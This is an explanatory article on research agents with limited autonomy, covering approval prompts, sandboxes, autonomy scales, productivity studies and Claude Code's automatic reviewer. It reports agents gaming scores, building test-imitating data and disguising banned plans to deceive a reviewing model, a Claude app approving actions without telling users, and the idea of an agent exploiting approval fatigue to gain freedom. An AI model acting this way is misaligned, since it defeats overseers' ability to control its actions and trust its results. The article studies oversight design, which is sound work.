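# AI research agents with limited autonomy: designs between the chat assistant and the fully autonomous agent

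## What lies between a chat assistant and an autonomous research agent

An AI research agent is a program built around a large language model that uses tools to do parts of a research project. It may search the literature, write and run code, read the output and choose the next experiment. A chat assistant, the simpler form in which most researchers first used language models, only answers in text, so a person carries out every step. At the other extreme, a fully autonomous research agent plans, runs and writes up a study with no human decision between the assignment and the result.

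Many working systems fall between the chat assistant and the autonomous agent. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific discovery, treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum and notes that some products commonly described as assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already behave partly like agents. An agent that takes actions saves people time, but it can also do damage that text alone cannot. A restricted design is worth having if it still saves much of that time and prevents much of the damage.

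### One experiment, done twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training change makes a small language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees.

With a chat assistant, she asks for relevant papers, then for ways to build training examples, then for a training script. She copies the script into an editor and runs it on a graphics processor. When it crashes, she pastes the error message into the chat and copies the corrected version back. After training, she runs the sycophancy test and asks the assistant what the scores might mean. The assistant may have supplied most of the ideas and all of the code, but she ran everything herself. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, uses the term "AI as Consultant" for this arrangement,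 in which the person asks and evaluates.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 retrain models to reduce unwanted behaviours. People chose ten behaviours, including sycophancy, as well as the tests, the models to be retrained, the rules and the budget. The agents then worked without human involvement. Four "librarian" agents surveyed earlier methods, and then five research agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, described it in a short paper without results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. On sycophancy, the agents tried 221 methods, and the best closed 26% of the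 gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

| Step | With a chat assistant | With the agents of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the behaviour and the tests | Researcher | Researchers, before the run |
| Find earlier methods | Assistant suggests, researcher reads | Librarian agents |
| Pick a training change | Researcher, from suggestions | Research agent |
| Write the code | Assistant drafts, researcher fixes | Research agent |
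| Allow the code to run | Researcher | A second model |
| Run the training | Researcher | Research agent |
| Score the retrained model | Researcher | Separate scoring program |
| Decide what to try next | Researcher | Research agent |
| Judge what the result is worth | Researcher | Researchers, after the run |

The agents still had restrictions, although a human no longer made a decision partway through the process. The second model read each method's code and blocked any that used test data or borrowed answers from a stronger model, and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing one test at all.

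Zimmer and colleagues also describe arrangements in which the researcher keeps some of those decisions. In one, a coding agent writes and runs the code for a single task, and the researcher reviews the output before assigning the next. In another, the agent follows a research plan and runs experiments in a loop on its own, inside a closed container, while the researcher checks in occasionally to correct its course. Their longest such session ran for over 20 hours.

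### Four things a designer can limit

When an agent runs the experiment, a designer can adjust its autonomy by changing who approves its actions, where its code runs, which tools it has, and how long it works between checks.

A person can allow or refuse each consequential action (per-action approval), a second model can decide in the person's place (an automatic reviewer), or the agent can act without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate agent replaces the user in deciding whether Codex may cross a boundary, but the boundary itself does not change.

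The agent's boundary is the sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files and network addresses its code can reach. The same training script can run on a researcher's own laptop, where her passwords and email are stored, or in a container with no outside connections.

An agent's tools are separate from its location. An agent with a general command line can do nearly anything the computer around it allows. An agent with a bounded tool set has a short, fixed list of operations. For the sycophancy experiment, three might be enough: submit training data, start a training run, and read the score. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds that information matters as much as tools, since an agent cannot act on a database it has never seen.

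The time between human checks can run from seconds to days. In short-horizon delegation, a person hands over small pieces of work and checks the result after each. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent stops at a fixed step however well the work is going, from escalations, where it stops because it judges that it should ask. Escalation therefore depends on how well the model recognizes that it is in trouble. For software work, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, while the longest one in a thousand stretches of work had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

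These limits can vary independently. For example, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox and approval policy as two separate layers. A user can turn off approval prompts under any sandbox setting, including one in which the agent can only read files. The common default lets Codex edit and run code in the project folder but requires it to ask before accessing the network or editing files elsewhere. Web search has a separate setting, so an agent can receive search results even when the commands it runs have no network access.

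These design choices are not fully independent, though. An agent that must ask before every command cannot work unattended for an hour, so strict approval also determines how often a person checks on it. Safin and Balta argue more broadly that the less a person is around to correct errors, the narrower the agent's reach should be. They find two lopsided combinations workable: a powerful tool that a person triggers step by step, and a monitor that runs unattended but can only read. They write about regulated public-sector work, and their curves showing which combinations are viable are not based on measurements. Their reasoning still applies to research agents.

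### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the best-known scale for the human side of these choices. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and request. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

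1. Operator. The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, but takes no action that the user has not called for or approved.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. In the example the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis and hands over the reading. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
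3. Consultant. The agent leads, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take it over.
4. Approver. The agent returns only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential decision: a login screen, a missing access key, the format of the final report.
5. Observer. The agent produces the whole report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

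At level 4, the user is called an approver but rarely hears from the agent. An agent that asks before every command belongs near the bottom of this scale, because the user still controls each step. The sycophancy agents of Chen and colleagues belong at level 5 or very close to it.

Since the same model can fit all five descriptions, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the distinction with an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature. They rate each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows, and the second rating cannot exceed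 the first. They object that Feng and colleagues offer no procedure for assessing capability or for weighing the consequences of a given level.

In the original proposal, Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first tries a task alone, then gets increasing help from a user until it passes a chosen score. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But the amount of help an agent needs seems to reflect its capability more than a designer's choice.

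One product can operate at several levels, depending on its mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 products and placed ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same product anywhere from level 3 to level 5. Autonomy also varies between tasks within research projects. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and web search, rates its developers' own use of AI on a different five-step scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached the fourth step, at which the AI works alone within goals that people set. Designing the model and its learning algorithms stayed at or below the third, at which consequential decisions need human approval.

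### How much of the gain a design keeps

An autonomy level records how far the person has stepped back. It gives no indication of how much good work comes out, and the *ZGCM-1* developers attach that warning to their own scale. A comparison of designs needs a second number. One candidate is retained benefit, the share of the gain from chat assistant to full agent that a restricted design keeps:

R = (V_design − V_chat) / (V_full − V_chat)

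V is the useful output per hour of human time, including the time spent writing the instructions, answering approval requests and checking the results at the end. R is 0 for a design only as good as chat, 1 for a design as good as the full agent, and negative if the restrictions take more time than they save.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each row shows what a researcher gets from ten hours of her own time when she tests training changes. A result is sound if it holds up when somebody repeats the experiment.

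| Design (invented numbers) | Experiments run | Sound results | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent, approval before every command | 39 | 26 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent, plan review after each batch | 50 | 45 | 4.5 | 1.14 |
| Full agent | 60 | 40 | 4.0 | 1 |

For the approval design, R = (2.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. Approval slows the agent down without making its experiments sounder. With plan review the agent also runs fewer experiments, but the share of sound results rises from two thirds to nine tenths, so R is greater than 1.

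Similar ratios in the literature have a ceiling of 1, but R can exceed 1. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), "performance gap recovered" runs from 0, for a strong model that does no better than the weak model teaching it, to 1, for the best performance the strong model could deliver. Chen and colleagues score each retrained model by the fraction of the distance to a perfect test score that it covers. An R of 1 means only that a design matches another design, which may itself be wasting effort. Feng and colleagues point out that small errors compound when nobody intervenes, and Zimmer and colleagues report that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long. A person who catches either problem early can add more than is lost to the interruption.

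Human involvement does not always help. Anthropic's research agents made much less progress when the company prescribed a fixed workflow. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from ideas written by experienced researchers with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar performance. Neither experiment tested human review in the middle of a run, which produces the gain in the invented example.

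Few studies have measured how a single restriction affects research work. On the sycophancy task, Chen and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time. The agents closed about six percentage points less of the gap without the shared forum, and nearly nine less without the literature survey. Removing internet access caused no detectable loss. Each condition was run only once, so the internet result is only a hint that a closed environment may do little harm to this kind of research.

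R is also sensitive to how much human time the full agent needs. If the full agent in the table had produced its 40 sound results with one hour of human time, V_full would be 40, and the approval design's R would drop from 0.6 to about 0.05 although that design had not changed. R therefore means little for a long unattended run unless the human time includes the hours spent checking the run's output.

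### What a restriction is meant to prevent

The most visible danger is harm to outside systems. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, for instance by breaking into a website. According to the programmer Simon Willison, an agent may accidentally delete the wrong files or clear a live database, or it may obey malicious instructions that somebody has hidden in a web page or file it reads. He worries more about the second danger, an attack known as prompt injection.

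An agent can leak data if it can read private information and has a way to send it out. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. In an AI laboratory, the most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Long unsupervised plans are harder to spot because each step may look harmless to a reviewer who judges one command at a time, even when the whole sequence does not. More frequent checks help only if the reviewer looks at the whole sequence.

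An agent can corrupt research results without any access to the outside world. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, one agent was supposed to improve how a strong model learns from a weak one. It skipped the weak model and used the most common answer, because that was usually right. The researchers caught these cases on tasks with objective scores. When a human has to judge the work, flawed judgment can let errors through.

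A chat assistant can already give people harmful knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon. Limiting where an agent runs code or how long it works does little to reduce this danger if a person can read its answers and act on them.

The last danger is faster capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The loop that reduced sycophancy would work equally well with a mathematics test in place of the sycophancy test. The benefit and the risk here are nearly the same, so a sandboxed agent with an R close to 1 on machine-learning research also keeps most of the acceleration. Only a limit on which problems the agent may work on would separate them.

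### Permission and ability

All four limits remove permissions but leave the model's abilities intact. With the network switched off, a model can still write a program to upload a stolen file, but the program will fail because it has no connection. To remove the ability itself, a developer would have to train it out of the model or use a weaker model.

The difference matters when judging how safe a restricted agent is. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns money on its own and a level 4 agent that fails to. They argue that if the level 4 agent fails only because it needs a user to click "approve", the two carry similar risks. They also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to gain more freedom.

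Some limits on an agent's permissions are enforced more firmly than others. Chen and colleagues stored one test under a user account that the research agents could not read, so its protection did not depend on the agents' cooperation. Other rules relied on a reviewing model, and in eight of the 39 cheating cases the agent tried to mislead that model by disguising a banned plan. None of those eight methods came near the top of its leaderboard. But the agents were capable of deceiving a reviewer, so a restriction that depends on review has to work even when they try to do so.

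Whether a capability is withheld depends on the combination of model, sandbox, tools and approver, so a safety test of one combination does not carry over to the same model in another. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model with no sandbox and no approver. A legitimate Codex user can switch off both the sandbox and the approval prompts faster, with one command-line flag.

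## How much more an agent delivers than a chat assistant

A user who switches off an agent's restrictions presumably expects to get more done. People were debating the size of that gain long before today's systems existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* recounts his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but leaves the driving to the driver. Both kinds of software first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool, which is close to a chat assistant, then explains the calculation to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, so Karnofsky expected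 that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, and would be both useful and much safer that way.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents on both economics and intelligence. If a person takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and the person becomes a more expensive bottleneck as the software improves. A system that chooses its own data and its own next experiment can also learn more from the same effort than one that answers from whatever it was given. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and simply answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting does not help. It also leaves out the work of instructing an agent and checking what it did, and much of the later evidence depends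 on that work.

### The same request to a chat product and an agent

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang and Ma, 2026) compares two products from the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity Search answers questions with cited sources, while Perplexity Computer is an agent that browses, runs code, creates files and operates other online services. Ma works at Perplexity and Yang at Harvard Business School, and all the usage data come from the company. The users' requests cover general office work, including business, technology, finance and some science.

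Users tend to bring harder tasks to an agent, so Yang and Ma compared pairs of sessions in which the same person had opened Computer and Search with almost identical words. They drew 10,000 pairs from the three months after Computer's release in February 2026 and kept only those in which Computer had done something beyond searching, such as running code or editing a file. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The median was 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search.

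Machine time is an input, though, and an agent that did nothing useful for 26 minutes would score just as well. To gauge quality, Yang and Ma checked whether the user's next message contained a complaint, a correction or a repeated request. Clear dissatisfaction followed 1.3% of the agent's responses and 2.9% of the chat product's. The matching may favour the agent, because the sample includes people who tried Computer after a disappointing answer from Search.

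Computer is also not fully autonomous. It paused for the user in 38% of sessions and asked for approval in 24.2%. It therefore achieved its gain, whatever its size, with some restrictions already in place.

The headline result is that average completion time fell from 269 minutes to 36. Yang and Ma calculated these numbers without timing any people. They assigned each action in the agent's log the time a skilled professional might need to do it by hand: 5 minutes for a terminal command, 10 for editing a file, 15 for writing a new file or a piece of code, and half a minute for a click. They counted searching and reading as zero, since Search already does both. These times added up to 269 minutes for the average task. For the agent, they added a flat 10 minutes of human oversight to the 26 minutes of running time.

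The 269 minutes is an estimate of how long a person would take to repeat the agent's actions. It could be too high for two reasons. First, a chat assistant can also draft files and scripts, and pasting in a finished script does not take 15 minutes. Second, the method counts the agent's unnecessary actions as human labour saved. In an earlier study of a different agent, one participant complained that it had created ten files of more than a thousand lines each. Under Yang and Ma's scheme, those files would count as 150 minutes of useful work.

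The agent was also faster by two other estimates. A language model that saw only the user's requests estimated that the chat route would take 227 minutes, but it was also instructed to assume that the professional did every execution step manually. In interviews, 25 active users described speed-ups from 5 to over 300 times, with a median of about 25. The agent would still be faster on average unless the assumed human times were about seven times too high, so the finding that it is faster is hard to overturn. How much faster is much less certain, and Yang's own summary of the paper describes the magnitudes as "approximate orders of magnitude".

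Retained benefit is output per hour of human time, and by that measure the gain looks even larger, at 27 times (269 minutes against 10). But the 10 minutes is also an assumption, and if reviewing the agent's work took an hour, the advantage would shrink to about 4.5 times.

### When delegating pays

Yang and Ma explain their result with a simple cost model. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, where a step is something like one lookup, one calculation or one command. With a chat assistant, the person has to plan and carry out every step, at a cost of c_chat each. With an agent, the person pays a fixed cost F once, for writing the assignment and reviewing the result, and each step then costs only c_agent. The agent is cheaper when

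F + c_agent × n < c_chat × n

Moving the terms in *n* to one side and dividing gives the break-even length:

n > n* = F / (c_chat − c_agent)

Typing a question into chat also takes a small, fixed amount of effort, so F is strictly the extra fixed effort the agent requires. Chat is the better choice for tasks with fewer than n* steps.

The paper's averages are 2.66 minutes per step with Search and 0.46 with Computer. With F at 10 minutes, n* = 10 / (2.66 − 0.46), or about 4.5 steps. The 0.46 may already include some of the oversight, but even if c_agent were zero, n* would only fall to 3.8. The average task in the sample took about 100 steps, so by these figures nearly everything except a quick question is worth delegating.

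The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If F is an hour, which is not much for checking a piece of research, n* rises to 27 steps. If a chat user needs only a third of the assumed time per step, n* is 23. With both changes, the average task takes almost as long with the agent (about 86 minutes) as with chat (about 90).

The same formula gives a rough idea of where a restriction would hurt:

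- Approval prompts raise c_agent. Half a minute of human attention per step moves n* only from 4.5 to 5.9, but adds 50 minutes to a task of 100 steps. At 2.2 minutes per step, the agent has no advantage left at any length.
- Handing over work in short pieces means paying F repeatedly. If a person divided 100 steps into 25 pieces and spent 10 minutes on each, the total would be 296 minutes, against 266 with chat. Reviewing four steps should take less than 10 minutes, so this is a pessimistic case, but pieces can clearly be too short to be worth delegating.
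- A sandbox or a small tool set leaves the price of most steps alone and rules some of them out. The person has to do those, at c_chat.

### Twenty students, two tools

The most direct controlled comparison is smaller and older. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) had 20 students work on software problems with GitHub Copilot, which completes code and answers questions in a chat panel, and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands itself. All the students used Copilot at least weekly, and none had used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of problem, which was either fixing a bug in an existing project, adding a feature to one, or collecting data from the web and analysing it.

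| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's own time per correct solution | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| The same, plus the agent's running time | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The students in this study solved 2.4 times as many tasks with the agent. The improvement was 35 percentage points, which summaries often give incorrectly as 35%. The students did not finish sooner. The agent halved the time they spent on instructions and checking, but they had to wait while it worked, and one wrote of "just kind of sitting there".

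The comparison depends heavily on whether that waiting time counts. The published averages do not cover failed attempts, but if those took as much human time as successful ones, Copilot produced about 0.6 correct solutions per hour of the user's time and OpenHands about 2.9, nearly five times as many, with waiting left out. If the user does nothing useful while the agent runs, the OpenHands figure drops to about 1.3, roughly twice Copilot's. The study also had only 20 participants, and the Copilot average rests on about five correct solutions.

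Much of the saving came from routine setup. Before running anything, students with Copilot had to install the right versions of the programming language and packages, which took one of them about eight minutes. They could paste error messages into the chat but still had to type the commands themselves. Students with the agent hardly mentioned this stage. The only problems that nobody solved without the agent were the two data-analysis problems, which come closest to research.

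A majority of the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some found the agent's changes hidden or hard to control. The students solved more tasks with OpenHands but tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The models are also old by now, since the study took place in April and May 2025. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the Copilot users chose among that model, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Newer models would surely raise both success rates, but their effect on the gap is harder to predict because a better model also makes a better chat assistant.

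### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers a longer period and many more people. It tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's open-source software is developed, from 2022 to 2026 as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers made about 40% more commits, the small bundles of changes in which programmers save their work, after adopting autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, and 180% with autonomous agents, which complete an assigned task on their own.

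Autocomplete, like a chat assistant, leaves every action to the person. If it stands in for chat, interactive agents, which keep the developer close to the work, delivered (140 − 40) / (180 − 40), or about 71%, of the gain in commits that autonomous agents brought over autocomplete. This is a very rough estimate, because it counts commits rather than useful output per hour and because the people who adopted autonomous agents generally kept using the other tools too.

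Commit counts also overstate how much work reached other people. With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, but the number of released versions rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the steps people still have to do, such as reviewing changes before they are merged into the main program. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human review. This is the bottleneck Gwern described. Although Gwern did not draw this conclusion, if human review already limits the final output, slowing the agent down a little may reduce that output by less than the commit figures imply.

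Another GitHub study is less favourable to agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents meaningfully sped up only projects that were new to AI tools. They added little speed in projects whose developers already used code editors with built-in AI, which is much closer to the comparison between agents and chat assistants. In both groups, agents made the code more complex and led to more automated warnings. This study measured projects, while the previous one measured individual developers, and neither assigned the tools at random.

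### Why the trials stopped working

The obvious remedy is a randomized trial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, ran one between February and June 2025, though it compared working with AI to working without it, not agents to chat assistants. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the main details. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

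In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result applies to early-2025 tools used by programmers who already knew their projects very well, though people often cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down. It is also unclear whether the result is about agents. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant had trouble remembering whether agents had played any part at the beginning. Cursor is also hard to classify, since *Quo Vadis?* lists it among assistants, while Demirer and colleagues describe the trial as a test of agentic tools.

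METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Tasks took the ten developers from the first trial an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The following February, METR (2026) called the data unreliable evidence of AI's current effect, mainly because many developers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

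Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose such a developer has one job like that and nine others that take two hours either way. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the large job, the trial finds no saving. For this reason METR thinks its raw results are probably a lower bound. The participant in the first trial also admits to holding back important or daunting tasks, so the 19% slowdown may have been affected by some of the same bias.

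Developers often do something else while an agent runs, and METR found it hard to measure how long a task took when someone was working on two at once. This particularly affects comparisons between agents and chat, because the freedom to do other work is a large part of what an agent offers.

Methods without a control group tend to overestimate the gain. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The analysis treats that as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. One reason, according to Epoch AI, a research group that used a related method on OpenAI's Codex, is that nobody would have written some of the code by hand because it would have taken too much work. The same objection applies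 to the 269 minutes at Perplexity. In a separate sample, Yang and Ma found that 23% of requests to the agent involved at least one kind of task that the same group of users never brought to Search. Users evidently value such work, but less than the many hours it would have taken them to do it manually.

METR (2026) later tried to get around this with a survey asking 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. According to a news brief, *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value. These are self-estimates, which METR's first trial had shown to be unreliable. Even so, the gap seems believable, since a researcher may use AI to spend an hour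 building an elaborate data display that would have taken longer by hand but was never worth more than an hour's work.

### What is known about research

As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled study in which researchers use a chat assistant for some projects and an agent for others. METR's software trials also seem to have no sound successor. METR has proposed shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout.

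Trials of agents in other fields use different baselines. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent that helps IT administrators manage the rules for who may log in to company systems. Administrators with the agent were 43% faster and 48% more accurate than those without it. But this is narrow administrative work, and the result does not show how much of the gain could have come from good advice in a chat window.

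The closest data on research come from the 295 science requests in Yang and Ma's data. The estimated time saving for these was 83%, slightly below the overall 87%, and it depends on the same assumed minutes. The gap in machine time was a factor of 26, the smallest of all 18 subject categories, compared with 48 overall. Yang and Ma suggest that chat was enough for many of these users because they only wanted a concept explained, a task quite different from training a model or running an experiment.

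Research may also need a larger F than office work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on computer tasks from a range of occupations. The agents finished 88% to 97% faster, but they produced lower-quality work and sometimes fabricated material. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), a review of studies on literature searches, data analysis, programming and clinical decisions, likewise says that the gain depends on who checks the output, and that reviewers of articles and grant proposals are already reaching their limits. An invented number in a results table looks much like a real one, so a researcher may have to rerun the analysis to find it. F then approaches what it would take to do the work without the agent.

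## A person approves every action: Claude Code's permission prompts

Checking an agent's finished work takes time, and so does supervising it while it runs. The strictest form of supervision is per-action approval, which was the default in Claude Code until August 2026. In principle, this design prevents the agent from doing nearly anything dangerous on its own, because a person must approve every file change and every transfer of data off the computer. In practice, the protection depends on how carefully people read the prompts. Most of the evidence on this comes from software work, some comes from office tasks, and none comes from research projects.

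### What the agent could do without asking

Staufer and colleagues describe Claude Code's original default as read-only. The agent could open files and search a project but needed explicit approval to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic's documentation now calls this setting Manual mode and lists most actions that reach the network among those that trigger a permission prompt.

Suppose the researcher studying sycophancy had used Claude Code in this mode. The agent could have read her training script and earlier results without asking. It would have stopped for her approval before editing the script, before installing a missing package and before starting the training run. If the run had crashed, she would have had to approve the correction and the second attempt separately.

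She could have reduced the number of prompts by granting standing permissions. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule always triggers a prompt, and a deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode. An allow rule can be as narrow as permission to run one project's tests, or it can cover every command that starts with "python". The Python rule removes most of the protection, since a Python program can delete or upload files as well as train a model. Machine-learning researchers therefore face an awkward choice between approving every run and writing a rule to allow all Python commands, because nearly all their experiments are Python programs.

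Claude Code also has modes that change the restriction for a whole session:

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs simple file commands, such as move and delete, inside the project folder |
| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it |
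| Auto | Carries out most actions, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Bypass | Carries out nearly everything, with no check |

A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts, by limiting the damage an unapproved command could do.

### The switch to an automatic reviewer

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an automatic reviewer that users could switch on in place of the prompts. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through a cloud provider still had to opt in. On October 22, the company said it would extend the default the following week to most Claude apps on the same three plans.

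According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Most unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and any action in them that needs approval fails unless a rule allows it.

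Even before the switch, Anthropic's general Claude app sometimes let a model approve actions without telling users who had selected "Needs approval", according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compared five commercial agents in May and June. In one case, Claude created an email draft this way.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reasons about the action at more length before deciding.

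The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. It judges both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session.

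In March, Anthropic published error rates for this system. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the longer second check cut that to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real cases of overreach by Claude that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

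Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Cursor, which makes a competing code editor, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare the reviewer with people. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

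The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both checks on every command would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than the reviewer caught alone, and let the other 110 through.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is usually called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified it as a core vulnerability.

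But fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start of a session. They may have been used to clicking through prompts in their ordinary work, failed to recognise a dangerous shell command, or seen no reason to protect a test environment. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue but would do little for a user who cannot tell what a command does.

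### What users did with the prompts at work

Anthropic found that people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. It had reported 93% in March. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If users should refuse three prompts in a hundred, a perfectly attentive user will approve the other 97. Most agent actions also seem fairly safe. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of agent actions through the company's developer interface appeared irreversible.

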